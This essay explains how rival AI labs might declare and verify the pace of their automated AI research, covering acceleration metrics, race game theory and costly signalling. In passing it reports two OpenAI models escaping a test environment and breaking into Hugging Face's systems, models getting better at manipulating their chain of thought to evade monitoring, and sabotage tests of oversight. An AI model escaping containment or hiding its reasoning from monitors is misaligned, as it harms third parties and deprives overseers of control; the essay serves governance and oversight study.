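# Confidence-building declarations between rivals about the pace of their internal AI research

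## What would a lab declare, and why would a rival doubt it?

A pace declaration is a statement to rivals, a government or the public about how fast a lab's internal AI research is moving and how much of that research AI does. "Lab" here means any company or state body that develops the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The idea comes from arms control, where rival states have long told each other about weapons tests, reactors and biological research so that neither has to assume the worst. It became relevant to AI in 2026, when labs reported that their models were doing much of the work of building the next ones, and senior people at those labs began asking for a way to slow down together, though none of them could see how fast the other labs were moving.

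### How a lab builds a model

A researcher picks a problem, such as making a model better at long calculations, and designs an experiment that might solve it. Someone writes the code, runs it on compute (the processing power, mostly specialised chips, that labs use to train and run models), reads the result and decides what to try next. Ideas that work on small models go into a large training run, which engineers have to keep from crashing. The lab then tests the finished model and may or may not release it. In Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark describe most progress as a grind of scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again, with paradigm-shifting ideas arriving years apart.

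Models now do much of the work in the middle of that sequence. Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged in May 2026, and by the company's account it can run a well-specified experiment at least as well as a skilled person. In one trial, Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open question in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. People chose the question and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents proposed the hypotheses and designed every experiment. The result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models. OpenAI described a similar situation in September. Fortune (2026) reported that several OpenAI teams had stopped holding office hours for stuck researchers because agents now handled much of the troubleshooting, but that people still set priorities and decided whether to scale, pause or deploy a system.

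All of this is automated AI research, the use of AI systems to do the work of building better AI. Recursive self-improvement goes further, with AI systems designing and building their own successors with little or no human direction. People at the labs use this second term inconsistently. Favaro and Clark wrote in June that Anthropic had not yet reached recursive self-improvement. Three months later, Anthropic's chief executive used the term for AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI, and wrote that this was starting to happen across the industry (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). A lab could therefore truthfully deny recursive self-improvement in the narrower sense while admitting it in the broader one.

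An ordinary tool speeds up work once. A model that speeds up AI research helps to produce a better model, which speeds the research up again. What holds this loop back is whatever does not speed up, a point that computer scientists call Amdahl's law. If models take over tasks that used to fill a share *s* of the time, and do them *k* times as fast, the whole process runs faster by

1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*).

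If models take over 80% of the work and do it ten times as fast, the whole process runs about 3.6 times as fast as before. This figure is an acceleration factor, the present rate of progress divided by the rate in a stated earlier period. Infinitely fast models would raise it only to 5, because people would still do the remaining fifth at the old speed. If people did only 5% of the work, the same tenfold speedup on the rest would give a factor of 6.9, and the ceiling would be 20. The factor therefore depends heavily on how much of the work people still do, which an outsider has almost no way to see.

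The main dispute is whether the human part will keep shrinking. Favaro and Clark concede that nobody knows whether today's methods can produce good research judgment, and they consider a stall possible but unlikely. They also report that people at Anthropic can no longer review code as fast as Claude writes it. Experiments also require compute, however little human time they take. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa argued that more AI-written code is evidence of a helpful technology, not of "a great leap."

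### What "dangerously" could mean

The most obvious danger is speed. If a lab produces new models faster than its staff can test them, find out how they fail and secure them, its safety work falls behind.

A lab might move at a modest pace and still lose human direction of its research, with nobody choosing the experiments or able to explain why they worked. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), wrote that the core challenge is to automate research in a way that keeps people a part of it.

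Oversight can also weaken while the pace of research stays constant. OpenAI monitors its models mainly by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out on the way to an answer. Pachocki reported that OpenAI can rely on this less and less. Models have become better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing their reasoning down. A lab in that position could declare an acceleration factor of 1 and still be less safe than it was a year earlier.

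A useful declaration would have to contain more than a speed. It might give the acceleration factor and the period it covers, the research decisions that people still make, the compute used for automated research, the strongest model in internal use, and how well staff can still monitor it. A rival would also care about some of these for competitive reasons, since a lab that is quietly speeding up may soon be impossible to catch.

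### Why launches reveal little

A rival can see which models a lab releases, but not which ones it uses internally. Anthropic's chart of its code output marks separate dates for when staff got access to Claude Mythos Preview and when the model was announced. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. Five days later, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, it revealed that a stronger, unreleased model had found a proof for one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics.

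Labs never release some of their models. In July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face caught the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own testing. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that one of the models was a research prototype that OpenAI had never meant to release. If it had stayed in the test environment, outsiders might never have heard of it.

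Launches can even be misleading, because a lab that keeps its best models for internal research will look from outside as if it has slowed down.

### The race as a game

In this example, two labs, A and B, can each race or slow their automated research. The payoffs below are invented, with A's listed first.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

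A does better by slowing if it is sure that B will slow (4 against 3), and by racing if it is sure that B will race (2 against 0). Game theorists call this an assurance game. Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B slowing. Slowing is then worth 4*p* to A, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2, so slowing is better only if *p* is above two-thirds. A lab that is 60% confident that its rival will slow will race, even though both labs would rather both slow, and the rival can reason the same way.

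A pace declaration tries to raise *p* above that threshold. B should be wary of one, because A has an incentive to announce that it is slowing even if it has already decided to race. In the table, a racing A gets 3 if B slows and only 2 if B races.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* uses the more common name for the situation, but a true prisoner's dilemma is worse. If the 3s in the table were 5s, each lab would do better by racing whatever the other did. Even with perfect information about B, A would then not slow unless racing carried some penalty. It is not obvious which of the two games the labs are playing. Anthropic says it would slow if others verifiably did, which amounts to a claim that it prefers the 4. Yet Favaro and Clark also call the incentive to defect quietly "enormous", because whoever carries on while others pause could inherit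 the lead. B therefore has to guess A's preferences as well as its pace.

### Four things that are easy to confuse

Suppose A announces that its acceleration factor has stayed below 2 since January. This is a declaration, which may or may not be true. If A and B agree to exchange such figures every quarter, the exchange is a confidence-building measure, an agreed sharing of information or access that is intended to reduce mistrust and usually carries no power to compel or punish. Verification begins when someone checks A's figure against evidence that A does not fully control. A binding limit would require the factor to stay below 2, with consequences if it did not.

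A lab can honestly declare an alarming speed without breaking any rule, and a government can pass a limit that nobody can check. Favaro and Clark also distinguish detection from verification, which is a higher standard. Roughly, detection means noticing a secret training run if one takes place, and verification means giving others good grounds to believe that none is taking place. They think even detection is much harder for AI than for other technologies, because training runs use general-purpose inputs and are far easier to hide than missile silos.

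### Who asked for what in 2026

In its June 4 essay, Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow or temporarily pause if systems existed that let labs verify one another's restraint, and if other developers at or near the frontier did the same. Such a pause would need several labs in several countries, and an agreement on what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. Favaro and Clark wrote that one lab could stop alone at once, but that this would mostly change who was in front. The following week, OpenAI called for an international organisation that could, among other things, make it possible to slow frontier development, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*.

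On July 28 more than 1,200 lab employees, including Amodei and Pachocki, published a short statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi counted a little under half of the early signatures as Anthropic's and considered SpaceX's AI division, formerly xAI, the conspicuous absence. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes Danny Sawyer of Google, who thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good but signed because he thought having a plan was better than panicking. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, complained instead that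 the text was too soft.

Pachocki went further in an essay on September 6, writing that no lab had solved alignment (getting AI to try to do the right thing by human standards) or monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Pachocki called for shared safety bars that governments would mandate and that auditors, agencies or international bodies would enforce, and for voluntary slowdowns until those bars exist. Pachocki also illustrated the race problem by explaining that OpenAI was steering its research towards recursive self-improvement because it saw no other way to stay at the frontier.

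Amodei's essay followed on September 12 and proposed three steps. First, labs would admit embedded assessors, outside evaluators who work inside a lab with nearly the same access as staff. Second, labs in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach terms with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what others did. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind voiced support within hours. However, Amodei said American labs could slow only as much as their lead over China allowed.

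### The quarrel over motives

Many people did not believe them. The June essay appeared days after Anthropic had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public, and Giansiracusa doubted that it was "a genuine call to slow down." By September, Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, had listed several grounds for distrust, including Anthropic's coming share sale, at an expected valuation of $2 trillion, and the charge from the investors David Sacks and Bill Gurley that a slowdown brokered by the leading labs would freeze their lead. The Korean journalist 정 (2026), in *'개발 속도 조절' 주장하지만 속셈은 복잡한 美 AI기업들*, pointed to a simpler gain, that labs training fewer models save enormous sums and keep earning from existing ones. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, noted that OpenAI had worked to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits.

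Chinese observers read the calls in much the same way. *GT Economic Investigates* (2026), published by the state newspaper Global Times, concluded that the American labs wanted to keep their market dominance, and pointed out that the same companies were still accelerating in compute and new models.

The labs' replies were uneven. Anthropic did not answer Scientific American's questions in June. Amodei's September essay acknowledged the accusations of hype and regulatory capture and said the company had tried to put caution before speed. Altman said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do, but according to 정's article, the company was reportedly already considering a delay in June over its valuation, which makes the decision weaker evidence of sacrifice. Huxiu's *三位AI巨头CEO同台辩论* (2026) reports that Altman also told a San Francisco conference that it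 was dangerous for a lab to make slowing down conditional on its rivals doing the same, which conflicts with Anthropic's conditional offer.

Sacks proposed that the labs show they mean it by slowing down now, without waiting for the government. This test is weaker than it sounds, because a lab that sincerely prefers mutual restraint still gets 0 in the table above if it slows alone, so it would fail along with the insincere labs. A front-runner's self-interest is also weak evidence about its sincerity, since it gains from a frozen race whether or not it is afraid. Admitting embedded assessors is more informative because it gives outsiders something to examine. But the most likely candidate for the job was METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Olson reported that sceptics were already objecting to its financial and personal ties to Anthropic.

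## How can the pace of research inside a lab be measured?

Even an honest lab would have trouble stating its own pace, and a mistaken declaration can mislead a rival as much as a lie would. Staff can't measure progress directly, so they have to infer it from things they can count, and these counts disagree widely. *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, concluded that existing evidence was not good enough to measure automated AI research or forecast its course.

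A lab can measure its research inputs (chiefly compute and staff), its degree of automation (how much of the work AI does), its output (the capability gained per month or year) and its oversight (how well people understand and control what happens). Only output is pace in the strict sense. A lab can see its inputs and degree of automation sooner, but it then has to guess how they will affect output.

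*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics that cover all four. It rates each for feasibility and for sensitivity, meaning how much a lab might lose by disclosing it.

| Metric | What it records | Feasibility | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Research benchmarks | AI scores on research tasks | High | Low |
| 2. Human–AI comparisons | Results of people, AI and mixed teams on the same tasks | Moderate | Low to moderate |
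| 3. Oversight tests | Share of deliberate AI sabotage that a lab's checks catch | Low to moderate | Low to moderate |
| 4. Misalignment tests | Tendency of models to deceive, sabotage or cheat | High | Low to moderate |
| 5. Compute efficiency | Fall in the compute needed for a fixed score | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
| 6. Staff surveys | Researchers' own estimates of their speedup | High | Low |
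| 7. High-stakes decisions | AI's part in major research choices | Low to moderate | High |
| 8. Researcher time | Hours people spend on each activity | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| 9. Defect reviews | Faults in AI-made work, by level of human review | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| 10. Subversion incidents | Real attempts by AI to undermine research | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
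| 11. Headcount | Number, seniority and performance of researchers | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
| 12. Compute distribution | Compute spent on each activity | Moderate to high | High |
| 13. Capital share | Compute as a share of research spending | High | Moderate |
| 14. Permission lists | What AI may do without human approval | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |

Six of these metrics suit a regular declaration, because a lab could report them every quarter as a number or a short list: compute distribution, capital share, researcher time, AI use in high-stakes decisions, compute efficiency and permission lists. Chan and colleagues recommend reading the metrics together, since none tracks automation perfectly.

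### Compute and money

Compute distribution measures how a lab splits its processing among training, evaluation, experiments, serving customers and internal inference. Inference means running a finished model, and internal inference includes running the agents that write code and conduct experiments for staff. If internal and external inference both double, the lab may simply be growing, but if internal inference quadruples while external inference only doubles, the lab is probably handing more research to AI. Labs already track compute closely to control costs, so the hard part is sorting it into categories, which two labs may define differently. More efficient models also make the figures harder to interpret, because they do the same research with less compute.

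OpenAI's experience last summer shows why the whole distribution of processors across models matters. On August 7 it found early evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, and it restricted work on the model to more secure environments. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, in the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) the company analysed, the processors allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the following week. Those allocated to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the drop. These percentages imply that the total fell by only about 2%. A declaration that covered Astra alone would have given correct figures but suggested a steep slowdown.

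Capital share, a simpler measure, is the percentage of a lab's total research spending, including salaries, that goes to compute for research. The share should rise as AI takes over work that people used to do, but it can also rise with no change in who does the research. Suppose a lab spends $8 billion on research compute and $2 billion on other research costs, a share of 80%. If the price of compute rises by half and the lab buys the same amount, the share rises to 86%. A single very large training run can have the same effect.

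Headcount can be a misleading measure of research pace because it may not fall as AI takes over the work. Chan and colleagues point out that people may become more valuable just before full automation, since each of them directs more machine work. A lab could therefore be hiring while its research accelerates.

### Who does the work

A lab would measure how researchers spend their time by installing software that sorts what is on their screens into categories such as writing code, designing experiments, directing an AI or checking its output. A shift from doing the work to directing and checking it would be strong evidence of automation. However, the software would not record thinking done away from the screen, and it could not distinguish careful review from inattentive scrolling. A change in the company's priorities can also shift how researchers spend their time.

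OpenAI has published a comparison of AI agents' running time with human labour. In mid-August, its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, where an agent-workday is eight hours of running time. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* puts this at 24.8 agent-hours for each eight-hour human day, with many agents running at once. The ratio was below 1 before June.

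This ratio measures how long agents work rather than what they produce. An agent that spends six hours on a dead end adds as much to it as one that spends six hours on a discovery, and a model that did the same jobs in half the time would lower it. The human side of the ratio is also imprecise, because OpenAI counts everyone in the research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure. Other usage counts have risen even faster. OpenAI reported that median agent use among its research staff, measured in tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), was 56 times as high in June 2026 as in November 2025. The company expects overall progress to lag behind its activity counts because other bottlenecks remain.

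Success rates measure useful work more directly, but they depend heavily on the task. More than half of the successful agent tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI's November update, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), added researchers' time and their views on AI to its measurements. Drawing on that update, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference systems. A lab could therefore raise its average success rate just by assigning its agents more checks on training runs.

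### Who makes the decisions

A lab that automates all its coding but none of its decisions differs from one where AI chooses the experiments. Chan and colleagues propose that staff fill in a short survey whenever they approve something major, such as a large training run, a division of compute between teams or a release. Staff would record whether AI proposed the options, supplied the analysis or made a recommendation that people adopted largely unchanged, and what oversight they exercised. The answers are subjective, since two managers who accept the same recommendation may disagree about whether they or the AI made the decision.

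OpenAI sorted its agents' output by research activity and found that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the tokens. This is weak evidence that people still make the plans, because an agent can state a decision such as "Run the second experiment" in a handful of tokens, even if carrying it out may take millions.

A permission list records what AI systems may do and how much human approval each action needs. It might let an agent start a small experiment alone but require a person's consent to change production code or launch a large run. Labs that use agents have to set these rules anyway, so writing them down is fairly easy. But the list describes policy, and practice can drift from it when a tired reviewer approves everything or a team gets a standing exception. Comparing the list with the decision survey would help show whether the approvals are more than a formality.

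### Anthropic's three measurements

On September 17, 2026, five days after Amodei's essay on pacing, Anthropic published figures on its own research. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers the share of AI research that AI performs, the oversight of AI agents, and the allocation of compute.

Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. Leading is a stricter test than contributing, so this estimate is consistent with Claude writing more than 80% of the company's merged code in May. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, describes the worry as a shift from AI that collaborates to AI that makes consequential decisions, including which direction research should take.

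The 26% figure comes from ratings by Anthropic's own models. Models can rate far more work than people could read, and random errors would mostly cancel out over many ratings, but a consistent bias would not. Suppose a researcher types one vague sentence, an agent turns it into a plan, and the researcher approves the plan. A model that usually credits the person in such cases would understate AI's share every month, and one that usually credits the agent would overstate it. If a lab also changed its rating model between two reports, part of any change in the figure could come from the new model. People could re-rate a sample by hand to estimate the bias, and a declaration should give the result alongside the headline figure.

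The second measurement concerns how well Anthropic can oversee and intervene in the actions that agents take on its systems. This is hard because an agent may pass dozens of tasks to other agents. Chan and colleagues define an oversight gap as the difference between the oversight that research needs and the oversight it gets, so the gap can widen even if reviewers work as hard as ever. One way to estimate part of it is to tell an AI to sabotage an experiment in a realistic copy of the lab's systems and see how often the lab's checks catch it. Another is to recheck a random sample of AI-written code and count the faults that reviewers missed. Counts of real incidents are harder to interpret, since a lab that improves its monitoring will report more of them even if its models behave no worse.

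Anthropic chose compute allocation as the third measure because compute drives the work and is, in its view, among the easiest inputs to verify. It expects all three sets of numbers to shift if labs start coordinating their pace. The September values therefore describe a lab competing with its rivals, and a later drop in one of them would also need interpretation.

### How much better the models get

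Output measures come closest to what a rival wants to know. One is compute efficiency, which a lab can measure by tracking how much compute it takes to reach a fixed score on a test. If the score took 100 units last year and takes 50 now, efficiency has doubled. If it also doubled the year before, the pace has not changed and the acceleration factor is 1. Calculating this factor means comparing two growth rates, so a lab needs good measurements from at least three dates.

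Efficiency gains can also depend on the size of the training run. Chan and colleagues cite a comparison between the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in small training runs and 26 times as efficient in runs 30 times larger. A lab that tested a new idea only on small models could badly underestimate its effect on large ones. Efficiency also doesn't measure the best achievable score, which may stay at 75% even as reaching 50% takes less compute every year.

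A capabilities index tracks the ceiling better. It combines many benchmark results into a single score, so that models from different dates can be compared. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast over the latest two years as over the two before, with the change coming in April 2024. On METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks that models can complete, the acceleration was 40% and came in October 2024. Labs also track pretraining loss, which is a model's average error in predicting text after its first stage of training. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

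Automated research probably did not cause the 2024 acceleration. Claude wrote only a low single-digit percentage of Anthropic's code until early 2025, and Epoch AI noted that the acceleration roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning. An index can show that progress has sped up without showing why. METR (2026) explained in a July note that isolating AI's contribution also requires estimating what human researchers and extra training compute contributed.

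Capability tests lag behind the research because they require a finished model, and by then the research behind a capability may be months old. Measures of automation give an earlier signal but can miss a sudden change. If AI does everything except choose the research direction, a lab will report a very high degree of automation and perhaps only modest progress. Automating that last step could then speed up the research enormously while barely changing the reported share of automated work.

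### Why the numbers for one lab disagree

In June Anthropic reported that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. In a March poll of 130 of its research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. The company also asks each new model to speed up the code for training a small AI, and in April Mythos Preview achieved an average speedup of about 52 times. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides an outside estimate of the lab's actual progress, with large uncertainty. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that estimate as roughly a doubling of the pace.

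| What someone measured at Anthropic | Multiple | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of a small training program after Claude rewrites it | 52 | The program before the rewrite |
| Code merged per engineer per day | 8 | 2024 |
| Staff members' estimates of their own output | 4 | The same work without AI |
| Improvement in models' ability to do well-specified tasks | About 2 | The pace a year earlier |

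All four could be accurate, partly because they use different baselines. The staff poll compares working with AI to working without it, whereas an acceleration factor compares one period with another. If AI had already doubled the staff's output a year earlier, a fourfold gain today would mean their output had only doubled over the year.

More code is also a poor proxy for more research. Anthropic said the figure of 8 almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain. One reason, according to Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, is that AI makes it easy to write code of very low value, so engineers might be less than twice as productive even at a lab where AI wrote 90% of the code. Some of the extra code at Anthropic does jobs that nobody would otherwise have bothered with, such as cleaning up old problems, which may be worth doing but may not bring the next model any closer.

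Most of the remaining difference comes from work that AI does not speed up, the limit that Amdahl's law describes. It is tempting to put Anthropic's own figures into that formula, since Claude writes over 80% of the code and engineers merge eight times as much of it. The result would be

1 / (0.2 + 0.8/8) = 3.3.

But the formula needs the share of research time that a task used to take, and Claude's share of the code does not measure that. If coding had taken half of the time and now took none, research would go only twice as fast. The speedup would also be at most twofold if half of the time went on waiting for experiments that nobody can shorten. Making staff four times as fast at everything else would then speed up research by a factor of 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/4), or 1.6.

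Anthropic and Redwood Research disagree about how much faster staff would have to become to double overall progress. Anthropic estimated that it would take about ten times the uplift it had observed, or roughly 40-fold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts the figure at around fivefold, for a speedup equivalent to each researcher simply working faster. In Amdahl's formula, these estimates correspond to fairly similar assumptions about how much of the research process is sped up. A fivefold speedup doubles the pace if it applies to about 63% of the process, and a 40-fold speedup doubles it if it applies to about 51%. Nobody has measured that share to within 12 percentage points, so a lab that declared an overall factor calculated from staff productivity would be relying mostly on its guess about the share.

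### Asking staff, and testing them

Staff surveys are the easiest way to estimate how much AI speeds up research, but a randomised trial gave good reason to distrust them. From February to June 2025, METR studied experienced programmers working on their own open-source projects. The programmers listed tasks they intended to do, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each one and compared the completion times. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), although the programmers believed it had made them faster. The trial tested the tools of early 2025, so it cannot be used to estimate how agents affect researchers' speed today, but it shows that experienced people can be wrong about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down.

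Starting in August 2025, METR tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools, using ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones on more than 800 tasks. The original programmers took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new programmers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. These results suggest a modest speedup or none, but METR (2026) considered them unreliable and thought the true speedup was probably larger.

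The trial broke down because programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, though METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. In a METR survey, 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. The trial therefore missed many of the people and tasks that AI helped most. Some programmers also worked on something else while an agent ran, so they could not say how long the first task had taken.

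A lab that ran such a trial on its own staff would probably have more trouble. Its researchers are among the heaviest users of AI, and every task they did without it would delay the lab's research. METR has considered shorter trials with higher pay, and trials in which everyone gets the same fixed tasks. Fixed tasks would stop participants from holding back tasks that suit AI best. But someone has to specify the fixed tasks in advance, and models already do best on well-specified work, so the trial could overstate how much AI speeds up the rest of research.

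## When does a declaration tell a rival anything?

Suppose a lab has found a measure it trusts and knows that its research is moving three times as fast as a year ago, but announces that it is moving only 1.2 times as fast. A lab for which 1.2 was the true figure would publish the same sentence, so a rival can't tell the two labs apart from the announcement alone. Economists and political scientists have studied this problem since the 1970s, mostly for job applicants and armies. In their models, whether the rival should believe the announcement depends largely on how much a lying lab would lose by making it.

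### Talk that costs nothing

A statement is cheap talk if a liar can make it as easily as an honest speaker, but it can still be informative. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) modelled a sender who knows something the receiver doesn't, and a receiver whose response to the sender's report affects them both. They showed that the sender will reveal only a range that contains the truth, and that the receiver can learn more when their preferences are more alike.

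Suppose a rival thinks that lab A's acceleration factor is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 3, and A wants the rival's estimate to be 0.25 below the truth. The rival can't trust an exact figure, because A would understate it. But A can credibly say whether its factor is above or below 2.5. If A says "below", the rival will estimate 1.75, the middle of that range, and if A says "above", the rival will estimate 2.75. A lab at 2.8 wants the rival to think 2.55, so it will say "above", because 2.75 is closer to 2.55 than 1.75 is. If A wanted an estimate 0.5 or more below the truth, nothing it said would help the rival. The example assumes that A doesn't want to look too slow, perhaps because it has investors to impress, since a lab that wanted to look as slow as possible would always say "below".

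Other models, which *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces to work by Grossman and Milgrom in 1981, assume that people can withhold information but cannot lie. Silence then counts against a lab, because once the slowest lab publishes its factor, the rival assumes a higher average for the rest. That gives the next slowest a reason to publish, and so on until only the fastest lab stays silent. A real pace declaration falls between these models and cheap talk, since a lab can lie but may be caught. The rival can also infer less from silence if a lab might have an innocent reason for it, such as protecting a training method.

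### Signals a liar would not copy

In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), Spence asked what an employer can learn from an applicant's education if it can't observe ability. In his example, each worker in one group is worth 1 to the employer, and each worker in the other is worth 2. A unit of education costs workers in the first group 1 and workers in the second ½. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y* units and 1 to everyone else. The less productive workers get no education if 2 − *y* is less than 1, and the more productive ones get *y* units if 2 − *y*/2 is more than 1. Any requirement between 1 and 2 units therefore separates the groups, even if education has no effect on their work. If education cost both groups the same, they would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing.

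For labs, the equivalent of education might be a visible cap on the compute that research agents use. A lab that relies little on agents loses little by accepting the cap, whereas one whose agents do most of the research loses a great deal. This makes the cap a costly signal, meaning that a dishonest lab would lose too much by imitating it. An essay about the importance of caution is not a costly signal, because writing it takes both labs about the same effort.

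Spence's example also shows that a rival can ask for too much. Requiring 1.9 units of education separates the two groups no better than requiring 1.1, but it leaves the productive workers worse off.

### What a lie has to cost

Let *G* be what an accelerating lab gains if its rivals believe it is slow, *q* the probability that someone catches the lie, and *L* what the lab loses if caught. On average, lying leaves the lab worse off only when *qL* exceeds *G*.

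Suppose a lab gains *G* = 10 by making a false declaration and incurs a penalty of *L* = 50 if it is caught. If the chance of being caught, *q*, is 0.1, the expected penalty is 5, and the lab gains 5 on average by lying. If *q* is 0.3, the expected penalty is 15, and the lab loses 5 on average. The lab breaks even when *q* is 0.2. Detection also has to come in time, so if a lab needs six months to secure its lead, *q* is the chance of catching it within those six months.

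A harsher penalty can make up for poor detection, but only to a degree. If the chance of detection, *q*, were 0.1, the penalty, *L*, would have to exceed 100. If the gain from defecting, *G*, rose to 60, a penalty of 50 would be too small even if detection were certain. Favaro and Clark call the incentive to defect quietly "enormous", which corresponds to a very large *G*.

Harsh penalties can also deter honest labs from making declarations, particularly when measurements of the same lab disagree as widely as Anthropic's do. If checkers would wrongly accuse an honest lab one time in ten and the penalty is 50, the lab loses an average of 5 per declaration, so it might sensibly say nothing.

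### How far a rival should change its mind

Bayes' rule gives the size of the update. Let *p* be the probability that a rival gave to a lab being slow before it saw the signal, *s* the share of slow labs that would send that signal, and *f* the share of fast labs that would. The new probability is

*sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

A rival might start out thinking a lab is equally likely to be slow or fast. If 95% of slow labs and 90% of fast ones would send the signal, seeing it raises the rival's belief that the lab is slow from 50% to 51%. If only 20% of fast labs would send it, that belief rises to 83%. The wording could be identical in both cases, but fewer fast labs find the signal worth copying in the second. How many do depends on whether *qL* exceeds *G* for most of them.

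In the race game described earlier, a lab slowed only if it was more than two-thirds sure that its rival would slow. The first signal leaves a rival well short of that confidence. The second is enough if a lab that is slow now stays slow. But a rival that began only 20% sure would still not slow, because the second signal would make it only 54% sure.

### Paying now or paying later

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways leaders can make their commitments more credible. They can tie their hands by arranging to suffer later if they don't follow through, usually because voters or other audiences would punish them. Or they can sink costs by paying up front for something like mobilising troops. A lab would tie its hands by signing contracts that let customers leave if its acceleration factor passed 2. It would sink costs by spending a billion dollars on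 systems for monitoring its agents before anyone demanded them. An honest lab would never lose customers through those contracts, but it would still spend the full billion on monitoring. Tying hands also raises *L* directly, while money already spent doesn't affect whether the lab would gain by lying later.

Quek, in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, added two more. Installment costs are incurred later whatever the sender does, while reducible costs are incurred at the start but can be partly recovered through later conduct. In Quek's experiments, all four mechanisms could improve credibility when the costs were high, and reducible costs could do so even when they were low. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018), in *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, found in a survey experiment that both tied hands and sunk costs affected how members of Israel's parliament assessed resolve.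 But resolve is a willingness to fight, and a lab declaring its pace wants to convey nearly the opposite.

In *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report for Georgetown's CSET, Imbrie, Daniels and Toner applied the four mechanisms to AI. Their examples include public commitments to test models (tied hands), large testing facilities (sunk costs), continuing to account for the chips in data centres (installment costs) and investment in interpretable models (reducible costs). Anthropic held back its first Claude model until another company had released something similar, and they counted this decision as an installment cost too. The delay may have lost Anthropic customers, but release dates are poor evidence about research pace.

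### Why reassurance is harder than a threat

In *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (2026), Yoder argued that states find it harder to show good intentions than to show resolve. A rising power that makes threats while it is weak will probably be even more willing to fight once it is strong, but one that cooperates may only be waiting until it is stronger. Yoder's example is China in the early 2000s, which had reason to cooperate with US-led institutions whether its intentions were friendly or hostile. A lab that is behind in the race has the same reason to look harmless, whatever its intentions.

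Honest senders may also hold back, because convincing signals often make them vulnerable. A state that cuts its army to reassure one neighbour becomes weaker against the others, and a lab that slows to reassure OpenAI may lose ground to Google DeepMind. If only 30% of slow labs sent the signal despite that risk, and 20% of fast labs sent it too, a rival that started at even odds would see the signal and put the chance that the lab is slow at only 60%. The rival may also not know why a lab slowed down. The lab might fear its own models or be short of chips, and only the first reason would suggest that it will stay slow once the chips arrive.

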